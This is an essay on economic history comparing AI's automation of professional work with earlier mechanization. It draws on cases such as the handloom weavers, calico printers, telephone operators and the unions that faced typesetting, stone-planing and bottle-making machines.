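# Does automating high-status cognitive work differ from past waves of mechanization?

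## What is being compared, and what would make AI different?

High-status cognitive work is well-paid, respected work that people do mainly by reasoning, writing and judgment, usually after a long education. Automating it means transferring tasks from lawyers, programmers, doctors, analysts and other professionals to artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and historians often compare this change with the Industrial Revolution, when factory machinery displaced skilled craft workers in Britain from the late eighteenth century on, and with the spread of computers through offices after about 1950. They disagree about how well the comparison holds. In Pfeifer's interview *Can the Industrial Revolution Prepare Us for the AI Era?* (2025), the economist Siobhan O'Keefe calls early mechanization "very analogous to modern AI" in some ways, but sees no historical precedent for disruption to the kinds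 of task that AI now affects.

### Terms

Mechanization is the replacement of hand work by powered or automatic machinery. The spinning machines of the 1770s, for example, displaced people who had spun yarn on wheels at home. Automation is a wider term for any transfer of a task from a worker to a machine or program. Accounting software, for instance, took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, as the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement*.

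A task is a unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A radiologist reads X-rays, but also talks to patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff and keeps up with research. A program that reads X-rays automates only the first of these tasks.

Expertise is the trained ability to do a particular task that most people cannot. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both make quick decisions to prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Most controllers could work as crossing guards immediately, while a guard would need years of education and supervised practice to become a controller. Expertise earns a premium only while it is both necessary and scarce, so a machine that supplies it cheaply can hurt the people who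 have it.

Status is the respect that others give an occupation. The calico printers of eighteenth-century Europe, who stamped colored patterns onto cotton cloth, cared a lot about it. Simon's *Labour Relations at Manufactures in the Eighteenth Century* describes how they copied the organizations and code of honor of the guild crafts, partly to set themselves apart from servants and day laborers.

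Bargaining power is workers' ability to win better terms because refusing or leaving would hurt the employer. The same printers had this power in Amsterdam in the early eighteenth century, when skilled workers were scarce and workshop owners had little capital to get them through a stoppage. In 1729, after a short dispute, 500 journeymen (workers who had finished their training but worked for a master) reached a notarized agreement with 26 masters. It fixed piece rates and allowed only one apprentice for every seven journeymen.

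### Muscle and mind

The popular idea that earlier machines replaced muscle while AI replaces minds is wrong about whose work the machines took in both periods. *The Second Machine Age* (2014), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, contains a well-known version of it. In an excerpt in the magazine Policy Options, they write that computers are doing for mental power "what the steam engine and its descendants did for muscle power". The comparison is fair as a remark about energy, since steam engines supplied power on a scale that no workforce could match.

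Robert Campbell's *The London Tradesman* (1747), a guide for parents choosing a trade for a child, gives each trade's wages and the qualities a boy needed to enter it. In *Market Forces Shaping Human Capital in Eighteenth Century London*, Van der Beek and Justman (2013) coded his descriptions of 178 trades that took apprentices. Campbell mentioned physical strength for only 56 of them. An apprenticeship usually lasted seven years, and parents commonly paid the master a fee, or premium, at the start. Among trades with similar wages and similar costs of setting up in business, premiums were about 50 percent higher where a boy had to read and write, about 20 percent higher where Campbell thought the work ingenious, and about 20 percent lower where the work required strength. Van der Beek and Justman infer that trades requiring literacy or ingenuity took longer to learn and brought better social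 standing, while heavy trades were quicker to learn and brought lower standing.

The midpoints of Campbell's figures for a few of these trades, with an average for all 178 and van der Beek and Justman's estimate for laborers, give an idea of the range:

| Trade | Weekly wage of a journeyman (shillings) | Apprenticeship premium (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Watchmaker | 35 | 20 |
| Calico printer | 26.3 | 60 |
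| Coach wheelwright | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Cart wheelwright | 13.5 | 15 |
| Tailor | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Average of 178 trades | 15 | 13 |
| Common laborer | 5–7 | – |

A watchmaker earned five to seven times as much as a laborer. Not all skilled crafts paid so well. Campbell considered tailoring ingenious too, but tailors earned only a few shillings more than a laborer. The list also leaves out laborers, whose work did consist largely of muscle. The craft workers whom factories later undercut were selling expertise, which Autor divides into procedural expertise, the practiced steps that produce an object, and expert judgment, the ability to adapt those steps to each case. For example, a blacksmith who made two muskets to one design had to file and polish each part to fit its own gun, and no part of one would fit the other.

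Calico printing shows what happened when a machine replaced that kind of skill. Campbell wrote that a printer needed ingenuity, literacy and an ability to draw, and did not mention strength. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, the printer used an engraved block ten inches by five and had to line up each impression with the last to keep the pattern continuous. One color on a twenty-eight-yard cloth took 448 impressions, and a second color took as many again. Cylinder printing, which arrived around 1785, printed two or more colors in a single operation with a hundredth of the labor, and boys could now do what had been men's work. One Lancashire shop had fifty-five apprentices and only two journeymen, and *The Industrial Revolution* reports that a man who had served his time in the trade had "very little hope of obtaining employment". Simon reports that in 1786 eleven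 people signed a letter swearing to burn the works at Mosney and Manchester because the cylinders had ruined the journeymen's trade.

The history of calculation is evidence against the other half of the contrast, that machines have only lately reached mental work. Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* begins that history well before reliable calculating machines existed. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to compute some 200,000 logarithms and organized the work like a pin factory. A few mathematicians chose the general formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis broke them into simple steps, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the millions of additions and subtractions. The English mathematician Charles Babbage saw that a machine could replace this last group, and in 1832 he cited Prony's project as proof that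 the division of labor applied to mental as well as mechanical work. Calculating rooms still employed people after the machines came into wide use, which happened only after 1870. Daston thinks the machines may even have increased the number of people working there, and until the middle of the twentieth century the word "computer" usually meant a person.

Electronic computers then took over a large part of clerks' mental work. J. Lyons & Co., a London catering and baking firm, built LEO I, probably the first computer to run business applications, and was using it for the regular payroll by December 1953. According to Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024), an experienced clerk needed eight minutes to work out one employee's pay, while LEO needed 1.5 seconds. Chatbots built on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing, came into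 general use about seventy years later.

Daston also notes that calculation, once one of the three basic skills of literate people along with reading and writing, now hardly counts as an intellectual activity. This may explain why the muscle-and-mind story sounds right anyway. If people stop regarding a task as thought once machines do it, each new machine will seem to be the first to do mental work.

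Autor and Thompson reject a closely related claim, that AI is distinct because it gives machines abilities that had been uniquely human. Sewing clothes and analyzing blood samples were uniquely human too, until machines did them. Autor and Thompson argue that AI differs because it learns its abilities from examples, while earlier machines followed explicit instructions. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, sees the difference in breadth. He argues in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* that artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level cognitive abilities, could perform any cognitive task and so might leave few economic roles for people. Both claims are more careful than the one about muscle, and both concern what the machine can do. The effect on workers is a separate matter that depends on what they stand to lose.

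### Wages, status and bargaining power

People who fear for a profession may be worried about its pay, its status or its members' ability to say no to an employer. These often decline together, as they did for many calico printers, but one can decline without the others.

William Dunkin, a former miner from Cornwall, worked as a human computer for the *Nautical Almanac*, the British navy's book of astronomical tables. He worked at home in Truro and was paid by the piece. In 1831 the *Almanac* moved the work into one London office, and Dunkin was the only member of the old network to keep a place. The change involved no machines. He regretted the move for the rest of his life because, Daston writes, he had lost his "home and independence". His son Edwin became a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, under fixed hours and closer supervision of the kind his father had disliked.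 Edwin rose to be president of the Royal Astronomical Society, gaining a standing his father had thought out of reach for a computer.

Factory and office workers of the early twentieth century made a similar trade on a much larger scale. Autor credits mass production with helping to build a new middle class, whose members could afford full wardrobes and electric toasters, but the jobs left little room for judgment. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the management theorist, wrote in 1911 that each workman's task was "fully planned out by the management at least one day in advance". A lawyer might likewise keep her salary while software drafts the contracts and sets the order in which she checks them, and earnings statistics would show no loss.

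Employers can attack workers' bargaining power without cutting their wages. In Basel in 1794, calico printers learned that the factory owners had secretly agreed not to hire one another's workers without permission. A worker who left without it would have to wait six months for another job in the town. The owners used a code on discharge slips. A month written in letters meant the worker was free to move, and a month written in figures meant no one in Basel would hire him. Between 200 and 300 workers gathered to protest. They complained of "slavery" and "tyranny" but did not demand higher pay. The threat to leave had kept their wages up, and the town's factory commission agreed that the pact put them at a serious disadvantage. In Amsterdam, by Simon's account, printers lost bargaining power for a different reason. Foreign competition left many of them out of work after 1744, and the surplus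 of workers weakened the organized journeymen decades before the printing cylinder arrived. A fall in a profession's power today could also have causes other than AI.

### Five tests

The distinction between physical and mental work does not separate AI from earlier mechanization, so a comparison needs other questions. Five such questions apply equally to a trade in 1785 and a profession today.

1. Who loses? The artisans who lost out to the early factories were mostly adult men with long apprenticeships, and Autor notes that the factories made abundant use of children and unmarried women in their place. Losses among people near the top of the pay scale would be a different matter from losses at the bottom or the middle, both for inequality and for politics.

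2. What can the machine learn? The printing cylinder repeated an engraved pattern, and LEO carried out steps that programmers had written down. A system that learns from examples can pick up skills that nobody knows how to put into rules, and those are the skills on which professionals have mostly relied for their pay.

3. Do displaced workers have other good work to go to? Many home spinners moved into weaving, because cheap yarn meant more of it to weave. When power looms came a generation later, the handloom weavers had no such refuge, as Knowable Magazine recounts. New kinds of work do appear, but Autor and Thompson find that they usually benefit other people: displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. Discrimination and unequal schooling matter as well. O'Keefe told Pfeifer that when automation threatened routine manual jobs in the twentieth century, white workers were much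 more likely than Black workers to have moved up into analytical work ten or twenty years later.

4. How fast does the change come? For a whole economy the answer has usually been slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose finding appears in IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), dated the gains from steam power to after 1830, because the industries that first used it made up only a small part of the economy. A single trade can go much faster. Autor and Thompson quote Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who wrote that factories wiped out the small workshops of weavers and frame knitters "quite rapidly" after 1815, and add that working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising. National averages can therefore look calm while one occupation collapses. Speed matters to the people in it because a trade that shrinks slowly can do so through retirement, and one that shrinks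 quickly catches them in mid-career.

5. What power do the losers hold beforehand, and what do they keep afterwards? Calico printers had meeting places, strike funds and a scarce skill, and the cylinder made the skill plentiful. They had little political protection to fall back on. The authorities in Amsterdam jailed strike leaders in 1744, and Manchester had no seat in Parliament before 1832. Doctors start from a stronger position, since the law reserves much of their work for them, and Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to resist if AI makes it possible for nurse practitioners to take over more diagnosis.

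This last test also bears on politics, specifically on democratic control over AI, which is the ability of voters, legislatures, courts and regulators to set rules for AI and make its developers and users obey them. For example, a law could require a doctor to confirm every diagnosis by an AI system, with inspectors and courts to enforce it. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 did something similar for an earlier technology by regulating child labor in factories and requiring inspections. Lawyers, analysts, engineers and civil servants do much of the work of writing and enforcing such rules, so if they lose standing or bargaining power, the public may have fewer people able to insist on them. Autor and Thompson fear more broadly that a democracy in which most citizens look like claimants and few like contributors "might not survive for long". They think a steep fall in workers' share of national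 income could cause a crisis well before machines can do everything.

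## What happened to the pay of skilled craft workers when machines took over their work?

The handloom weavers of the British cotton industry are the best-known case of pay collapsing during mechanization. Machinery had made them prosperous before it helped to ruin them. Better-documented workers, such as American telephone operators, had smaller losses, which fell mainly on people already in the job.

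### The boom in handweaving and its end

Cotton cloth takes two main steps: spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into fabric. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 around 1795. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) explain that yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still wove it by hand, mostly at home, so weavers were in short supply. In the good years between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

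The power loom, which wove cloth mechanically in a factory, hardly mattered before 1806 and spread slowly for some years afterward. Acemoglu and Johnson take most of their figures from series the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Power looms | Weaver's weekly pay (pence) | Factory worker's weekly pay (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
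| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | few | 240 | 121 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 | 2,400 | – | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 14,150 | 99 | 124 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 187,000 | – | 75 | – |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 | 100,000 or more | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – | – | – |

Weavers' weekly pay fell by 59 percent between 1806 and 1820. They went from earning twice as much as factory hands to earning a fifth less. Prices rose by only about a tenth between the early 1800s and the early 1820s, so most of the loss came from lower pay rather than inflation. Weekly figures also understate the loss, because weavers were working longer hours. By the 1830s, observers estimated that they worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week.

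A weaving family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn an estimated 52 shillings a week in 1814, 23 in 1820 and 12 in 1833. Rent, loom repairs and similar costs took about 5 shillings a week in 1814 and still took more than 4 in 1833. This left about 47 shillings for food, clothing and everything else in 1814, and less than 8 in 1833.

Average pay in the cotton industry fell almost by half, from about 200 pence in 1806 to about 108 in 1820. In 1806, 90,000 factory workers earned 121 pence and 184,000 weavers earned 240. In 1820, 126,000 factory workers earned 124 pence and 240,000 weavers earned 99. (Acemoglu and Johnson's text puts the 1820 workforce at 336,000, but the two groups add up to 366,000, and their average fits only the larger number.) The average fell because weavers' pay fell by more than half, not because people moved into lower-paid factory jobs, since weavers made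 up about two-thirds of the workforce in both years. Meanwhile, cotton grew from about 1 percent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent in 1811–13.

### How much of the fall the power loom explains

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the weavers' decline mainly to automation. A summary of their work, MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), says more simply that the power loom spread between 1800 and 1820 and wages collapsed "as a result". The dates do not fit this explanation well, because piece rates for weaving muslin, a light cotton cloth, were already falling at Bolton after 1800, when almost nobody used a power loom.

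In 1813 the country had 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers. The historian David Landes, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, estimated that a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom in the first decade of the century and up to seven and a half times as productive by the mid-1820s. Even at the later rate, 2,400 looms could have replaced only 18,000 weavers, less than a tenth of the total. Yet weavers' pay had already fallen a long way. Acemoglu and Johnson's industry average of 150 pence for 1815 implies roughly 165 pence for a handloom weaver, if factory pay was near its usual 120. On that estimate, about half of the fall in weavers' pay between 1806 and 1820 had happened by the end of 1815.

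One likely reason is that the trade became crowded. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little money to start and could be done at home, and the number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans, but they also write that the trade "generally did not need a great deal of skill". High pay in the 1790s was therefore probably due more to a temporary shortage of weavers than to scarce expertise. The calico printers, who served seven-year apprenticeships, are a closer comparison than the weavers for a profession that requires years of training.

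War also lowered pay. The cotton trade depended on foreign buyers, and cotton goods made up 42 percent of British exports by 1814–16. Napoleon tried to close continental Europe to British goods from 1806, and Britain was at war with the United States from 1812 to 1815. The Colne family's earnings almost halved between 1814 and 1816, as the wars ended and markets were in turmoil. A few thousand new looms alone can't explain such a sudden drop.

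The evidence that the power loom lowered handweavers' pay is much stronger from about 1820. The 14,150 looms in use that year could have done the work of some 100,000 handweavers at mid-1820s speeds, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 looms. The power loom probably did more to make the fall in pay permanent than to start it. Pay fell further, to 75 pence in 1830, and never recovered, whereas a shortage of work caused by war might have ended with peace, and crowding might have eased as people left for better jobs.

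The number of weavers fell long after their pay did, so employment figures alone would not have shown their ruin for twenty years. In Wood's figures, as many people worked at handlooms in 1831 as in 1820, and the steep decline came in the later 1830s and the 1840s. These figures show little sign of the quick end after 1815 that *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) describes.

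### Why weavers stayed

By 1820 a cotton factory paid better than a handloom, but many weavers did not switch. Landes attributed this partly to "the obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not trade their independence for factory discipline. A weaver at home could choose when to work and sit down to meals with his family. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, described going into the mill as a loss of standing, in which a man who had been his own master, even a poor one, became a servant or a mere "hand". On this view, many weavers accepted lower pay to keep their standing and their control over the day.

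The weavers also had few other jobs to move to. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, and just 11,000 people worked in factory weaving in 1820. Employers filled most of these jobs with women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, so the factory average of about 120 pence is a poor guide to what a man could have earned there. Spinning, the obvious alternative, was already mechanized. Coal mining was expanding, but a Lancashire miner's daily pay was about the same in 1822 as in 1800. The weavers could not easily push their own rates back up either, because the law forbade them to organize.

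Weavers probably stayed in their trade by preference at first and later because they had little choice. In 1806 a weaver who moved to a factory would have taken a large pay cut. Once factories paid more, they had too few openings for 240,000 weavers. Factory work of all kinds expanded quickly only in the 1820s, by which time many weavers had spent years in a failing trade.

### Ricardo's change of mind

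In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. But in 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he wrote that replacing human labor with machinery is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". He still thought that landlords and capitalists would gain.

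Ricardo's argument rests on a worked example. A capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and equipment, and starts the year with £13,000 worth of food and other necessaries to pay his workers. They produce £15,000 worth of necessaries, of which he consumes £2,000 as profit and keeps £13,000 to pay them the following year. If he has half of them build a machine instead, he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessaries. After he takes his usual £2,000, £5,500 is left for wages, so he can employ fewer than half as many people as before. His profit, which Ricardo counts as net income, has not changed, but the total product available to support workers has shrunk. Ricardo wrote that his earlier mistake was to suppose that gross income always rises when net income does.

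In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior accepted the argument that machinery could lower the general level of wages if building it used labor that would otherwise have made goods for workers.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, which suggests that events, rather than theory, persuaded him later. From 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, where he would have heard a great deal about low wages, at a time when weavers' protests were feeding a wider demand for the vote. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that the weavers were the reason. His example is also about capital tied up in building a machine, while the weavers' trouble was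 that too many people, and later machines, were competing to make the same cloth.

Ricardo's change of mind was also narrower than people sometimes suggest. Mokyr and colleagues point out that he thought machinery would harm workers only in a fairly special case. He expected higher productivity to lead to more saving in the long run, which would raise the demand for labor again.

### What happened to everyone else's pay

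Losses in one trade matter less to a country if other workers are gaining, and economic historians have argued for decades about whether other workers were. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that British real wages (wages adjusted for prices) nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein replied in 1998 that real wages had risen by only about 12 percent between 1780 and 1840. Gregory Clark later estimated larger gains than Feinstein had, and Robert Allen combined parts of Clark's and Feinstein's work into his own series.

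Feinstein, Clark and Allen agree that real wages stagnated before 1815. For 1815 to 1851, Clark finds a rise of 51 percent, Allen 25 percent and Feinstein 21 percent. Their figures for money wages are nearly the same, so the gap comes from how they measure prices and, to a surprising extent, how they treat bread.

Clark calculated the price of bread from the price of wheat because he suspected that bakers had lowered the quality of their loaves. Allen used recorded shop prices and argued that they referred to a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. He also thought Clark's initial estimate of bread's share of spending, 18.5 percent, was too low. Clark had based it partly on a political pamphlet of 1734, and he later raised it. Allen put the share for bread and flour together at 28.5 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, mainly because he relies on prices that people actually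 paid. Using such prices seems better where they exist.

The weavers' real pay fell steeply between 1806 and 1820 whether measured with Allen's prices or Clark's. The choice of prices does affect estimates of when British workers as a whole began to share in the gains. On Clark's figures they began to do better soon after 1815, while Allen's and Feinstein's show no clear break from the earlier trend until the 1830s.

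Mokyr and colleagues call the painful transition "by and large a one-generation affair". Weavers' children could become mechanics, engineers or telegraph operators, occupations that barely existed, if at all, when their parents learned to weave. But for a weaver who was twenty-five in 1806, the transition lasted the rest of his working life.

### The Luddite trades

Machine-breakers calling themselves followers of "Ned Ludd" attacked textile machinery in several English counties between 1811 and 1816. The trades involved had different complaints, although people now use "Luddite" for anyone who opposes new technology.

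The protests began around Nottingham among framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-operated machine called the stocking frame. The frame was already more than two hundred years old, so it could not have been a sudden threat to their jobs. Mokyr and colleagues report that the Nottingham workers cared more about low wages and their employers' practices than about mechanization. In Lancashire, too, machines seem to have been convenient targets in wider disputes with employers.

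The croppers of Yorkshire come closer to the popular image. They finished woolen cloth by trimming its raised surface with heavy hand shears, a job that took much less skill with a machine called the shearing frame. They were well organized and, in Mokyr and colleagues' account, clearly meant to slow mechanization. According to figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*, the number of mechanically driven shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then, 1,170 of the 3,378 croppers were out of work and 1,445 had only part-time work, which left fewer than a quarter fully employed. The wars had also disrupted the woolen trade, so the machines may not account for all of this. Still, mechanical shears were far more common relative to the size of the trade than power looms were in cotton in 1813.

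### Telephone operators

Records from the early nineteenth century rarely follow one person from job to job. American census records do, with some effort, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used them to study telephone operators. An operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work was not a traditional craft, but companies wanted high school graduates with good hearing, quick hands and a calm temper, and it paid better than most jobs open to young women. In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. (AT&T, the dominant company, did not hire Black operators until after 1940.)

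AT&T then introduced dial telephones and mechanical switching, one city or exchange at a time. Each changeover took a few minutes, but similar towns could change over many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that had changed over with cities that had not, focusing on about 2,800 with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had changed over by 1940. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent right after the changeover.

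To find out what happened to the women who already had the job, the study linked more than 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next, ten years later. Women's surnames often changed at marriage, so it used family trees on a public genealogy site to make the links. It compared each operator, where possible, with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood, then checked whether the gap between them differed in cities that had switched to dial.

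Ten years later, operators in those cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators in the telephone industry, a reduction of about a third. Women over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Among those still working, about 10 percent had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change, and the typical pay of their occupations was around 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

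That last figure is an estimate of pay by occupation, based on what women in each occupation earned in 1940. It does not measure the women's own wages, so it would miss a pay cut within an occupation, and it leaves out women who stopped working. A small government survey from the time covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found other work, in jobs such as shop assistant, clerk and waitress. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before.

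Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate barely changed, although the estimate is not precise enough to rule out a modest fall. Among white, American-born working women aged 16 to 25, the share who were telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who were typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share who were waitresses rose by 0.8 points. The typical pay of the occupations they entered was about 1 percent lower.

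Feigenbaum and Gross find that most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. They suggest that employers found new uses for a supply of capable young workers. Cheaper telephone calls do not seem to have created these jobs. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. A thirty-year-old operator had spent years learning a job that no longer existed, whereas a newcomer could train for whatever jobs were available.

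### Patents and individual earnings

One occupation may be unusual, but Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern across the American economy in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*. They measured workers' exposure to new technology by how closely the text of important patents resembled descriptions of the tasks in each occupation.

In the early 1900s, the cylinder machine mechanized the highly skilled craft of blowing window glass. A patent for the machine closely matched the work that glassblowers did by hand. By 1905, many hand workshops had closed, and the wages of blowers and their assistants had fallen by 40 percent.

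For recent decades, Kogan and colleagues could track individual workers' earnings, even through changes of employer or occupation, by linking survey data on occupations to confidential Social Security records from the early 1990s onward. A fairly large rise in exposure (one standard deviation) was associated with a drop in earnings of about 2 percent over the next five years. The weavers lost far more, but the 2 percent figure is an average over many inventions, most of which affected only part of a job.

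Older workers lost more than younger ones. A four-year college degree made no meaningful difference. Workers who earned the most compared with others in the same occupation and industry lost more than twice as much as the average worker. This suggests that a highly paid member of an occupation tends to lose more than an ordinary member when a new technology does part of their work. It does not mean that surgeons lose more than cashiers.

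Kogan and colleagues think top earners lose more because much of their pay rewards skill with a particular generation of technology, and that skill becomes obsolete. In support, the gap between high and low earners is wider in occupations that require more experience. They doubt that employers simply aim new machines at their most expensive staff, because the pattern remains after they account for age, location, union membership and the employer's average pay. The study cannot prove their explanation, since a patent can resemble a job without an employer having used the invention, and nobody assigned technologies to workers at random.

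A later paper, *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023), separates technologies that replace labor from those that make workers more productive. It finds that when technologies make workers more productive, total pay in the affected groups rises, mostly because employers hire more people. New entrants earn more, but those already in the job earn less, and the losses are concentrated among white-collar, older and higher-paid workers.

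## Why did some threatened trades keep their pay and control while others lost them?

Some skilled trades kept their pay even after a machine could do most of their work. Within twenty years of the Linotype typesetting machine's arrival in the 1880s, American printers were working shorter days for about the same pay. Like the printers, American glass-bottle blowers had a strong union, but they lost most of their jobs to a machine introduced in 1905. Barnett studied printers, bottle blowers and stonecutters in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926). He concluded that the machine and the market largely determined how many craftsmen lost their jobs, and that unions had more influence over the pay of those who stayed.

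### Printers and the Linotype

In 1887 compositors still set type much as they had in the sixteenth century, picking metal letters out of a case by hand. The Linotype had a keyboard and cast a whole line of type as one piece of metal. A hand compositor averaged at most 1,000 ems an hour (an em is a unit for measuring set type), while a Linotype operator averaged 4,000 to 6,000. By January 1904 about 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada. Barnett calculated that doing the same work by hand would have required 36,000 compositors.

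The actual loss of jobs was much smaller. Fifteen New York printing offices that had installed 293 Linotypes by 1895 cut their printers from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two jobs per machine. The worst years were 1894 to 1896, when a business depression added to the unemployment. Cheap typesetting then led newspaper publishers to compete by adding pages, and after 1897 the extra work more than replaced the labor saved. The printers were lucky that publishers added pages, because cutting prices and selling more copies of the same pages would have given the extra work to the men who ran the presses.

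The International Typographical Union decided to accept the Linotype in 1888, when fewer than 100 were in use. From 1889 it required that only trained printers operate the machines. Local unions agreed to lower wages while members learned the keyboard, and several bought or rented machines for them to practice on. The union kept apprentices off the machines at first so that displaced printers could have the jobs. It also advised against cutting the price of hand work to compete with the Linotype. Its president, William Prescott, thought competing would require cuts of 40 to 60 percent, which would leave printers worse off than many unskilled workers.

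By 1904 machine operators in the ten largest American cities earned about 20 percent more per hour than hand compositors had in 1891, and they usually worked eight hours a day instead of ten. Many earned more than the union minimum. The main losers were older men who could not work fast enough. Some moved to small towns that had no Linotypes, and others left printing.

Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, credited this outcome to the union's strength. The economist John Commons went further, arguing that girls could have learned to run the machine in three months if the union had not kept them out. Barnett disagreed. Nonunion offices could hire anyone they liked, but they also put printers at the keyboard. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave up. Almost everything a hand compositor knew, except where each letter lay in the case, was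 still useful on the machine, and the operator had to apply that knowledge faster. The machine also cost nearly as much to own and house when it ran slowly, so paying lower wages was not worthwhile if the operators produced less.

The behavior of nonunion employers strongly supports Barnett's view, but a union could sometimes stop a machine that offered a smaller saving. History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded* describes earlier typesetting machines that worked three times as fast as a very fast hand compositor. These machines saved money only if youths or women on low wages sorted the used type for the next job. The London Society of Compositors refused to allow this, and London printers rarely used the machines, although some provincial newspapers did. The Linotype avoided the problem because printers could melt down its lines after use instead of sorting the type.

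### Stonecutters and the planer

The stonecutters tried to keep the stone planer out of their trade. It cut flat surfaces and moldings that men had made with hammer and chisel, and a typical planer did the work of seven or eight men. As planers spread in the 1890s, the Chicago union first limited their hours, then demanded a minimum number of hand cutters for each one. In June 1899 the union stopped the planers altogether, and machinery worth more than $100,000 stood idle until a strike across the city's building trades the following year.

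Keeping planers out of one city did little good if contractors could bring in planed stone from another. So in 1900 the national union banned shipments of planed stone to cities that had kept planers out. But the ban set members against one another. Cutters near the quarries earned their living by finishing planed stone, and when a distant branch complained, they often replied that they had not known where the stone was going and that the work was already done. Employers responded by founding rival unions that accepted unrestricted machinery. The national union repealed its shipping rule in 1908, and in 1913 it gave up most of its remaining claims over machinery in return for peace with the contractors.

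By 1915 the planer and other labor-saving tools had probably displaced half of the country's stonecutters. The price of Bedford limestone in Chicago fell from $1.85 a cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.12 in 1913, but cheaper stone did not create enough new work to save their jobs because builders were turning to concrete and terra-cotta. Some of a stonecutter's skill was useful at the planer, but claiming the planer operators' jobs would not have saved many stonecutters, because there was only about one operator for every ten of them.

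The cutters who remained did better than these losses suggest. Their hourly pay rose about 20 percent between 1900 and 1907, compared with 32 percent for bricklayers and 17 percent for granite cutters, whose work was closer to their own. Other building unions helped them enforce their rates. Many stonecutters were also immigrants who had learned the trade abroad, and fewer came when work was scarce, so the trade could shrink more easily.

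### Glass blowers and two kinds of machine

Glass-bottle blowers faced two very different machines within ten years, and their experience shows how much the machine itself mattered. Semi-automatic machines, which spread from 1898, pressed and blew the glass, but a skilled worker still gathered it from the furnace. At first these machines made only wide-mouth containers such as fruit jars. Two operators could make 4,300 quart jars a day, while three hand blowers could make 3,600.

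A rival union, the Flint Glass Workers, had tried to limit output so that machine-made jars would cost as much in labor as blown ones. The patent owner responded by licensing the machine to nonunion factories. The Glass Bottle Blowers accepted the machine and asked employers to give its members the new jobs. Blowers who switched to the machine probably earned about half their former pay at first, but by 1905 skilled machine operators earned as much as hand blowers. Demand for bottles was growing quickly for other reasons, and the number of hand blowers rose from 6,000 in 1897 to 9,000 in 1905.

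The Owens bottle machine, introduced in 1905, drew glass from the furnace by suction and needed no skilled operator. Labor for a gross (144) of pint beer bottles cost 10 cents by machine, compared with $1.47 by hand. In 1906 the machine's attendants earned 20 cents an hour, while a blower earned about $7 a day. The attendants did not control how fast the machine ran, so manufacturers had no reason to pay them a craftsman's wage. There were also too few attendant jobs to employ many blowers.

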